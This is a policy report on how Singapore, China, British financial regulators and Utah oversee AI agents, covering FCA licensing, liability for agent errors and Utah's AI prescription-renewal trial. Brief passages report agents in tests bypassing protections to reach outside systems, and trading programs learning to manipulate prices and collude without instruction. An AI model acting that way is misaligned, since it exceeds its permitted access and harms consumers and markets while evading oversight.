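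In 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled on contracts that software had made by itself. It found against Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange that had cancelled automated trades made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the other side had known of a mistake, the court looked at what the other side's programmer knew when he wrote the software. That software followed fixed rules, but an agent built on a language model can make a bargain that nobody wrote a rule for, so it is harder to say whose knowledge should count.

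Banks have more reason to pay attention. Singapore has proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions, which also cover agents. Conventus Law groups them with the non-binding guidance, but a bank that disregards its supervisor's expectations risks closer inspection in a way that a wholesaler doesn't. (British financial regulators also rely on existing law and supervision.)

A Chinese policy document of this type can't create fines, because the law on administrative penalties reserves that power for laws, regulations and formal rules. Wang Xinrui, a Chinese lawyer quoted in *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, says the document is aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and the largest platforms, and gives them rules for trials and rollouts. A state hospital would probably still treat it as an instruction, while a small private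 developer could more easily ignore it until a regulator made part of it binding.

Existing laws apply to that developer anyway. Serious breaches of the data protection law can cost up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, providers of AI software are liable for harm only if they were at fault. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, notes that under the official commentary, developers and providers owe a greater duty of care relative to users as an agent's autonomy increases. A company that gives its agent more freedom therefore takes on more legal risk, even if it ignores the opinions on agents.

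Companies react much faster when rules are binding, as they did with rules on another kind of AI. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration issued measures on services that imitate people for sustained emotional interaction, with effect from 15 July. ByteDance and Alibaba said they would disable the custom agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps by that date, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested at losing their chat histories. Some of those users may have lost a service that did them no harm. The measures exclude customer service bots and workplace assistants, so they probably don't affect most agents in banks or hospitals.

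Both documents favour deployment. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes a balanced approach of guardrails with "space for innovation" in its launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". An official who has to report progress towards 70% adoption has a reason to open a sensitive sector early, and the opinions contain no comparable target for safety.

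The opinions are more cautious about individual uses than that target suggests. In Sinocism's translation, agents should spread "from the easy to the difficult and step by step", and many of the uses in medicine, courts and government offices assist people rather than replace them. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think fears of catastrophe from agents are overstated, because people can still cap agents' spending, limit their access and shut them down. IMDA relies on similar limits, which work well when companies set them carefully, but a voluntary rule has the least effect on companies that don't.

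### Guidance that can change quickly

Both governments have a good argument for starting with guidance, which is easier to correct than a statute. IMDA calls its framework a "living document" and updated it to version 1.5 after 118 days, while the EU needed about eight months to pass the omnibus. China's authorities also promise to keep adjusting theirs, and their separate AI Safety Governance Framework has had a new version every September since 2024. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) discusses what the latest version, 3.0, means for agents.

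Revising a document quickly helps only if companies act on it and the revisions draw on good evidence. The AI Act will eventually require providers to report serious incidents, including ones they would rather hide. Singapore's framework has no such requirement, so although IMDA can update its advice in months, it may learn mostly from companies that are doing well. A short law could require incident reports and leave technical advice to guidance. Wang favours something similar for China, with narrow laws against typical risks while products are still changing.

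Chinese companies have begun writing rules for themselves, as the opinions encourage. In July, internet companies signed a pact on personal data and agents, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a broader convention led by a research institute under the industry ministry. Its eight commitments include stronger security and user protection, but also faster deployment of agents in industry, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

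Singapore's government may be moving towards firmer rules. Teo said in October that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026)). Its agencies had reported no cyberattack by an unsupervised agent, so the review did not follow such an attack on the government. The government is also running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly (CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026)). On 4 November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government was still developing safeguards and standards with industry, other regulators and international partners (AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026)).

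## AI agents in British finance under existing law

Britain, like Singapore, has issued guidance on agents instead of passing a law. That guidance carries more weight in finance because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already decides which firms may do business and can fine them or withdraw their permission. The FCA says of its general approach, "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI."

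The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out what the regulator expects of AI agents. It is addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It appeared right after Meta announced the British launch of its personal agent Muse, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026).

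### Which activities need permission

British financial law regulates activities, whatever technology a company uses for them. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, anyone who carries on a regulated activity without permission commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Payment firms need a licence under separate regulations. Replacing a human loan broker with software therefore doesn't take a company outside the law, and neither does calling the company a technology provider. According to the FCA, Parliament sets the boundary of regulation (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*).

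*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, information services, credit broking, financial advice and financial promotions among the activities that may need authorisation. The table shows roughly when each might need it.

| Activity | Probably needs no permission | Probably needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| Payment services | Reminding a customer that a bill is due | Ordering the payment from her bank account |
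| Information services | Explaining a statement she uploads | Collecting her balances from several banks |
| Credit broking | Explaining how personal loans work | Introducing her to a lender |
| Financial advice | Describing how index funds work | Recommending that she buy a particular fund |
| Financial promotions | Answering a question about a fund's fees | Urging her to invest in the fund |

The line is hardest to draw for advice. A search engine that describes index funds gives everyone the same text. An agent that draws on a customer's bank statements and her wish to retire at 60 may answer the same question with what amounts to a personal recommendation, even if nobody designed it to. The FCA acknowledges that this kind of personal context complicates the legal questions.

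An agent can also start carrying out a regulated activity after launch. If an update lets a budgeting assistant pay bills as well as list them, the company behind it may need a licence it didn't need before. The FCA says it will keep assessing agents as they change. A company that doesn't want to apply for a licence can pass the regulated step to a firm that already has permission, for example by letting a licensed broker introduce the customer to the lender. This is probably quicker, but the broker is then responsible for that step and has good reason to inspect the agent first.

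### What firms and their managers answer for

A firm with permission must also follow the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that took effect in July 2023. It requires firms to work to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm, giving people the information they need and supporting their financial goals. The rules apply to AI agents, even though they predate most of them. Suppose a bank's own agent moves spare cash into an account that pays more interest but takes 90 days to release the money. The bank can foresee that some customers will need the money sooner, so it should have the agent ask about that or keep some cash available. The bank must also monitor results, and might find that customers with irregular incomes pay more overdraft fees once they start using the agent.

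Because the duty is broad, the FCA doesn't have to predict every way an agent can fail, but firms can't be sure in advance what will satisfy it. Customers can't sue for a breach of the duty itself, but they can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for them and can order compensation.

Responsibility also falls on individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager if it shows that they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Buying the agent from another company doesn't change this. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to them. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part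 of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its supplier properly.

That precedent should worry managers who buy agents. The FCA expects firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create, and what controls would work in real time and under stress. Yet only 24% of firms in a joint Bank of England and FCA survey said they understood third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Firms' own controls also look incomplete. DIGIT reports that 94% of those completing the full survey had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

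For now, most firms limit the risk by restricting what agents can do on their own. Only about two of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had broadly autonomous agents, while 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for some actions. About 16% used agents to send automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. The survey is small and firms assessed themselves, so it is better evidence of large firms' caution than of how well their controls work.

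When the FCA extended the senior managers regime to most other financial firms in 2019, it left out firms licensed only for payments or electronic money. A technology company that offered a personal agent with only a payments licence would be subject to the Consumer Duty, but might have no named manager to hold responsible for the agent.

### An agent that moves savings and arranges a loan

Suppose a customer keeps £12,000 in an account paying 1.5%. She asks a personal agent from a technology company to find a better rate and arrange a £6,000 loan for a car. The agent moves £10,000 to another bank paying 4%, which earns her an extra £250 a year, and applies for a loan at 9.9%.

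The technology company needs a payments licence if its agent orders the transfer, and permission for credit broking if the agent introduces her to the lender. It doesn't need permission to recommend the savings account, because the rules on advice cover investments but not ordinary deposits. The developer of the underlying model probably needs no permission if it only supplies the model. The lender also has reason to check the technology company's status, because a lender that knowingly takes customers from an unauthorised broker may be unable to enforce their loans.

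A careful adviser would point out that borrowing £6,000 at 9.9% while holding savings at 4% costs her about £350 a year, and that she could pay for the car from her savings. If the lender pays the technology company commission, the company has little reason to build an agent that mentions this. The Consumer Duty would require the company to deal with this conflict of interest if it were authorised, but otherwise it would be subject only to general consumer law.

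Her bank also has to decide whether to act on the agent's instructions. The FCA expects firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent at all. In this example, her consent might let the agent move up to £10,000 between accounts in her own name until the end of June. The bank could automatically check the amount, the name on the receiving account and the date. That consent does not cover borrowing, so the lender should ask her directly before it makes the agreement. The law firm Wiggin reports that in March the four digital regulators suggested "prominent, in-journey consent renewal" for agents. However, she may approve those requests as carelessly as people approve cookies.

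The bank can make these checks only if it can recognise the agent. If the agent logs in with her password, the bank can't tell it from her. The Mills Review, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, calls for agents to have a verifiable identity and for customers to be able to grant them limited authority and withdraw it. But Britain has no definition of agent identity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, and the review warns that companies are starting to set standards that may be incompatible. Her agent might then carry proof of its authority that only one of the two banks can read.

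If something goes wrong, who pays depends on the kind of error.

| What goes wrong | Where the law starts | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal takes over the agent and sends £10,000 to a stranger | Her bank generally refunds an unauthorised payment and may claim from a payment firm at fault | Whether giving the agent her login details was gross negligence, which could cost her the refund |
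| The agent ties up £10,000 for a year, though she needs some of it in March | The transfer was within her consent, so the bank probably owes nothing and she claims against the technology company | How much care a court or the ombudsman would expect of an agent |
| A fake savings website tricks the agent into sending the money | Payment firms must reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into a transfer, up to £85,000 | Whether tricking her agent counts as tricking her |
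| The agent takes out a loan she didn't want | She can withdraw within 14 days, repaying the £6,000 plus up to about £23 in interest | Whether the loan binds her later if the lender reasonably believed the agent had authority |

The word "unauthorised" causes much of this uncertainty. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. She has authorised the budget but no particular payment, so it is unclear which payments she could later claim were unauthorised. The firm suggests that regulators could split authorisation into stages, starting with the user's permission for the agent to act within set limits. If the law then treated every payment outside those limits as unauthorised, that would settle some cases of hijacked agents, but not the case of the badly chosen account, where the agent stayed within its limits.

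Her remedy for that poor decision depends on whether the technology company needed permission. If the company needed permission and had obtained it, she can complain to the ombudsman. If the agent had only suggested the account and she had moved the money herself, the company might not have needed permission, and she would probably have to sue over a few hundred pounds.

The FCA and the Treasury are considering whether payment rules need to change for agents, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. Payment Expert (2026) notes that they could include any changes in the wider rewrite of payments law already under way.

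### Four regulators and the launch of Muse

A personal agent that shops, pays and reads email falls within the remit of three other regulators. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer and competition law, the ICO enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications. They work with the FCA through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

In April 2026 the forum said that agents were outpacing existing oversight and making liability, consent and control less clear, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The regulators still agree that existing frameworks cover most agents, as the law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes. The CMA has told businesses to disclose their use of agents where this could affect a customer's choice, have people review the agents' work regularly, and fix problems quickly.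 It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, whether a person or an agent misled the customer.

On 30 October the four regulators published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which explains how existing law applies to personal agents and how the regulators will work together. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers to set out what they expect of firms launching such agents (DRCF, 2026). They said that some firms had engaged early and constructively, but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes the letter and criticises the government for publishing no position of its own on agents that use public services for citizens.

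Early contact with a regulator can change a product before anyone uses it. Meta revised Muse's terms of use in talks with the CMA before the British launch, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). But the CMA did not detail the revised clauses, so other developers can't copy the changes and users can't judge them.

The ICO also spoke to Meta before the launch. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, says it told Meta that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public matters because an agent that reads a user's email also reads what other people wrote to them. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, through which the ICO will examine the technology and users' feedback as Muse develops. This could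 give the ICO evidence much sooner than complaints would. But because the scheme is voluntary, the ICO gets no such evidence about developers that decline to join one.

The ICO had already made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, stresses that these are only enquiries and that the ICO has found nobody in breach. He also reports that the ICO considers autonomy no excuse for poor compliance, but accepts that current methods of training large models make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law. In October the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence to inform guidance and a statutory code.

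### Help with testing

The FCA also tries to speed up deployment. Its Supercharged Sandbox, run with the chip maker NVIDIA, is for firms that are still experimenting, while AI Live Testing is for firms ready to try a system on real customers (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). A bank with a savings agent might first test it on invented customers in the sandbox, then use live testing to agree with the FCA what to measure when a few hundred real customers try it. In December 2025, the FCA named the first firms in live testing, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander.

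Neither scheme suspends the law, unlike Utah's trial of prescription renewals, so customers keep their normal protection. The firm learns early what worries the FCA, but gets no promise that the FCA won't act later. The FCA's *Future evolution of AI technology* presents live testing as a way to build trust and reduce risk. The Star credits the FCA's approach with helping British banks lead European rivals in trials of customer-facing agents, but that is a journalist's judgement, and London's large financial sector might have produced the same lead without it.

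The FCA also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, in which firms, technology providers and policymakers would work together on open questions. It had not set a date by late November. A good first question would be who pays for an agent's error, since the firms that might have to pay would all be present.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) reviews good and poor practice, drawing on lessons from testing, supervision and talks with industry. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports one of its conclusions, that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The review is likely to be less flattering than Singapore's published case studies, because supervisors also see firms that would never volunteer an example.

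### Should Britain write dedicated rules?

In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the financial regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that could cause serious harm. The Mills Review followed this criticism in July, as Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) notes. According to the summary in Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review*, the review relied on the Consumer Duty, the senior managers regime and rules on operational resilience. It did not recommend a separate regime for AI.

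Campaigners want a general AI law. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), organisations and experts criticise the government for failing to protect equality, privacy, the right to an effective remedy and other human rights from AI. The concern about remedies applies directly to finance. If a lender's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, she can complain and has rights under data protection law, but the lender does not have to carry out the kind of impact assessment that the EU will require for credit decisions.

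UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, argues against introducing extra regulation or guidance too early, and wants regulators to target specific points of real uncertainty. TheCityUK, which represents the wider financial industry, reports that its members need clarity on how existing rules apply when unregulated technology providers are involved. The FCA responds to calls for new rules by arguing that detailed rules would become outdated, and that firms need flexibility as technology and markets change. It believes its approach is also the best way to support growth.

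The FCA has the better argument about general duties, because the Consumer Duty already covers an agent that locks up money a customer needs. Its argument is weaker on payments, because flexible rules don't make clear whether a customer authorised a payment that her agent chose. A bank that can't tell may block every agent to avoid the cost. A short, specific rule on delegated payments could therefore speed up deployment as well as protect customers.

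### When many agents react alike

Supervising firms one at a time also misses harm that no single firm causes. Suppose a bank holds £8 billion for a million customers, and 100,000 of them have agents that watch savings rates. If a rival offers half a percentage point more, a customer with the average balance of £8,000 gains £40 a year by moving. If all the agents move their customers' money that afternoon, the bank loses £800 million in deposits. Every transfer benefits the customer, so the Consumer Duty gives the agents' providers no obvious reason to stop it. Bank runs have become fast even without agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

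Spreading the transfers over a week would cost each customer at most about 77 pence in interest. But a technology company has little reason to slow its own agents and can't see what its competitors' agents are doing. A senior manager there could take every reasonable step and still not know a run was starting.

In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that autonomous AI could amplify market swings and shortages of ready cash. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms. Agents may also learn to coordinate without instructions to do so. In a Wharton School simulation described by 凤凰网, trading programs that never communicated kept responding to one another's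 moves until they were manipulating prices. The CMA has a similar concern about sellers using agents to set prices, which it calls "agentic collusion". Competition law mainly targets agreements and coordinated conduct, which are hard to prove between programs that have never exchanged a message.

These market risks lie mostly in the future, since few firms expect agents to execute trades within a year, but many firms already depend on the same suppliers. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that surveyed firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the reported relationships with such providers. A faulty update at one of them could disrupt many banks at once, even if every bank supervised its own agents well. The Treasury can designate such a supplier as a "critical third party", which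 lets financial regulators set resilience requirements for it directly.

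## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah sets some of its own rules aside for companies that want to test AI, whereas firms that test agents with the FCA's help still have to obey every existing rule. In January 2026, Utah opened a trial in which software from Doctronic, a health technology company founded in 2023, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The software is not allowed to renew controlled substances, start a new prescription or change a dose. A doctor had to approve every renewal in the trial's first months, so the results published so far can't show how well the software would work alone.

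### The rules Utah set aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a rule written before a technology existed can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm the rule was meant to prevent. A trial should show whether to change the rule. The office can waive a rule only if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions two earlier agreements, one for a teenagers' mental health app and one for software that helps diagnose dental conditions.

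The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, it is the final version, signed in October 2025. It runs for 12 months from the last signature, and the service opened more than two months into that term.

Under the contract, the division takes no action against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals without a medical licence, as long as the company follows the agreed procedure. The division also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal handled by the software. Doctronic is exempt from some duties of telehealth providers, including creating a medical record and making it available to the patient. Privacy law still applies in full, and injured patients can still sue. Doctronic must send the office a monthly report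 and tell it about complaints and any harm it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has a week of tablets left but no refills. She opens a free account on Doctronic's website. To continue, she must acknowledge a notice that she is dealing with AI, with details of how the company will use her data and where she can complain. An outside company checks her identity. She then photographs her pill bottle, and the software reads the label and matches the name on it to hers.

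Next the software queries Surescripts, a national network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If the network shows a newer prescription at a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the software confirms the drug and dose and asks what she takes it for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses, and any laboratory tests she should have had.

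The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If it finds the renewal appropriate, the pharmacy receives an order for 30, 60 or 90 days, labelled as the work of an AI system. Where the trial still requires a doctor's approval, a doctor must approve the renewal before the order goes out. The software must pass the case to a doctor if her answers conflict or the case is too complex. She or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

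Medical Economics (2026) reports a fee of $4 per renewal, with a free video visit for patients the software doesn't clear. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic leaves it to the patient to tell the doctor who first prescribed the drug, although the renewal does appear in Surescripts, where the doctor's record system may pick it up.

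The weakest part of this process is the medical information it relies on. A pharmacy record shows that the woman collected her tablets, but not her blood pressure or her last kidney test. If her kidneys have got worse since her last appointment, her usual dose may now be too high, and she may have no symptoms to report.

### When the doctors step back

The signed contract sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

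Later accounts differ on how many prescriptions doctors will review in the second phase. State officials wrote in April that a doctor would still review prescriptions soon after the software issued them. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only a 10% sample, followed by random sampling in the third phase. This matters because the second phase is the first in which the software's mistakes can reach patients before a doctor has checked them. If one renewal in 200 contained a serious error, a review of all 1,000 would cover about five errors, while a sample of 100 would have only a 39% chance of including any.

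Reports have also disagreed about whether the threshold of 250 prescriptions applied to each class of drug or to the whole trial. The signed contract applied it to the whole trial, but Medical Economics was already reporting a separate threshold for each class in January. The state has since changed the contract so that each group of drugs moves to the second phase only after 250 prescriptions within that group. The office must still approve the move.

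Requiring 250 reviews for each drug group is a real improvement. With a single total, the first 250 patients might nearly all have taken statins or blood pressure tablets, and the software could then have begun renewing blood thinners by itself, though no doctor had checked how it handled them. The contract's drug list uses at least nine classes, so if the new groups match those classes, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals in advance. The drawback is a longer wait for rarely requested drugs, since a group with five requests a week needs 50 weeks to reach 250.

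Even so, 250 cases without serious harm are too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 1.2%, by the rule of three. Doctronic's founders expected tens of thousands of patients in the first year, and at 20,000 renewals a rate of 1.2% would mean 240 cases of serious harm. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without serious harm, which is 120 times the threshold. In the first phase, a doctor can also stop the software's worst mistakes before a patient takes the medication, so 250 cases without serious harm would not establish even the 1.2% limit for the software alone.

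The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no pass marks. The office must therefore use its own judgement to decide whether the software is ready for the next phase.

### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. The percentages are easier to follow when scaled to 1,000 requests.

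| What happened | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The software recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| The first doctor agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| The first or a second doctor agreed | 97% of recommendations | 698 |
| The software passed the case to a doctor | 28% of requests | 280 |
| The doctor agreed that it should have | 69% of those cases | 193 |
| The doctor found it overly cautious | 31% of those cases | 87 |

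Neither Fierce Healthcare's report nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of requests. Fierce Healthcare says only that the sample was small. If there were 100 requests, the true rate of agreement by the first doctor could plausibly be between 82% and 96%. With 1,000 requests, the range would narrow to 89–93%.

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The first doctor withheld approval only to ask for more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed those cases. The second doctor usually thought the request unnecessary, which raised the software's score from 91% to 97%. The score could only go up, because renewals that the first doctor approved weren't reviewed again. If another doctor had also reviewed those renewals and queried 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only 83% of the software's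 recommendations.

Utah officials say in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, that the reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. That suggests many disagreements with the software reflect ordinary differences between doctors. Doctronic also rated the risk in disputed cases, and no rating reported by the third month was higher than "minor-to-moderate". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page about the trial, says neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then.

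The office welcomed the software's caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would help the 87 patients in every 1,000 who waited for a doctor unnecessarily. But the five-month results come from the current version, so a retuned system would need its own testing.

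### Why agreement is not safety

The reviewers judged whether each renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered. If the woman taking lisinopril has failing kidneys and the software doesn't record this, the doctor reading its notes won't know. He will approve the renewal, and the trial will count a dangerous prescription as a success.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, makes a similar point in a letter to the licensing board. It wants evaluators to check whether the software misses important problems or wrongly refuses renewals, as well as whether it agrees with a doctor. It also warns of automation bias, which could raise the rate of agreement.

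An average can also hide the most serious errors. Two systems could both score 91%, but one might lose points because doctors wanted a few routine blood tests, and the other because it occasionally renewed a drug that would have caused a haemorrhage. In a stronger test, independent doctors would review each patient's full medical record without seeing the software's recommendation. Researchers would then follow the patients for some months to see who was hospitalised.

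The evidence from before the launch has the same weakness. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. Its AI chose the same main diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas renewals depend on how a long illness has changed. In a letter to the office, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that developers of such systems have relied on their own studies from settings unlike those where patients now use the software.

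### The board's demand for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor reconsiders the dose, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient could spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

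The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that doctors were still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. Officials also noted that the board's role is advisory, invited it to review the data, and complained that it had acted outside a public meeting. The state later set up a working group with the board.

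The state's reply is convincing for the first phase, when suspending the trial would have stopped renewals that doctors were approving anyway and removed most of the chance to learn about the software. But the reply doesn't address the objection to the later phases. Public Citizen supported suspension, partly because it feared that temporary supervision would soon fade. The American College of Physicians asked more narrowly that the board oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe. That request suits the risk better because it applies when the danger to patients increases.

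The criticism changed the trial. On 6 May the office considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the software should be required to have access to a patient's medical record. The strictest option would have required either the record or a free video visit with a doctor. The office instead chose to have Doctronic recommend these steps and record the reason when a patient declines both. It feared that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the trial might help most, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. But patients without a regular doctor could have met the strict rule by accepting the free visit, so the rule would have excluded only those who refused.

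The office also argued that full records would add little safety, because the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, which proposes laboratory checks for several drugs on the list. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for example, would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor at about day 90 and have current laboratory results on file. The office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a barbiturate found in some headache pills.

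The memorandum is more persuasive when it compares the software with ordinary practice. In many clinics, a covering doctor renews prescriptions from a queue and may barely look at the record. Utah's pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The office concedes, though, that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness.

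### What missed medication costs

Doctronic and the state argue that the present system also causes deaths. The memorandum cites estimates linking failure to take prescribed medicine to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable health spending. New patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for a first appointment, and according to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

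Only some of those deaths involve an expired prescription. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting medicine, which would be 37,500 deaths a year if the same share applied to deaths. His category includes people who can't afford their drugs, and faster renewals won't make the drugs more affordable. Other patients forget their medicine or stop because of side effects. Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah* quotes an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which the legal scholars Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the doctor Ravi Parikh question whether the trial targets "a clinically meaningful problem".

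A simpler remedy is for doctors to write prescriptions for a full year, which would avoid several renewals for a stable patient without any AI. Doctronic's own proposal cites an American Medical Association article on how much time this could save doctors. Year-long prescriptions wouldn't help patients who have lost their doctor, and those patients probably have the most to gain from Doctronic.

After three months, the office had heard reports of round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories, but it said it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It could test for a benefit by comparing how many days Doctronic's patients and similar patients elsewhere go without their medicine.

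Mello (2026) observes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that doctors let prescriptions expire partly to bring patients in for a check-up, where they may find other problems. An easy renewal removes that reason to visit. Whether this does more harm than good depends on how many patients would otherwise have come in and how many would have stopped taking their medication.

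### Federal law, responsibility and consent

Utah can waive only its own rules. Under federal law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a licensed practitioner, and a drug dispensed without one counts as misbranded. Public Citizen notes that it is unsettled whether a "practitioner" must be human. The question hardly arises while a doctor approves every renewal, but it will in the second phase. Utah answers that each prescription still carries a licensed doctor's name and that doctors set the protocol the software follows, but no court has tested this argument.

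Gerke and her co-authors also ask whether the software is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration, according to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. Gerke told the Illinois News Bureau that a state waiver doesn't automatically make unproven medical technology lawful under federal law. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, thinks the software meets the FDA's description of a device, and mentions a bill in Congress that would change federal law to accommodate AI prescribing. For now the dispute has little practical effect, because the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

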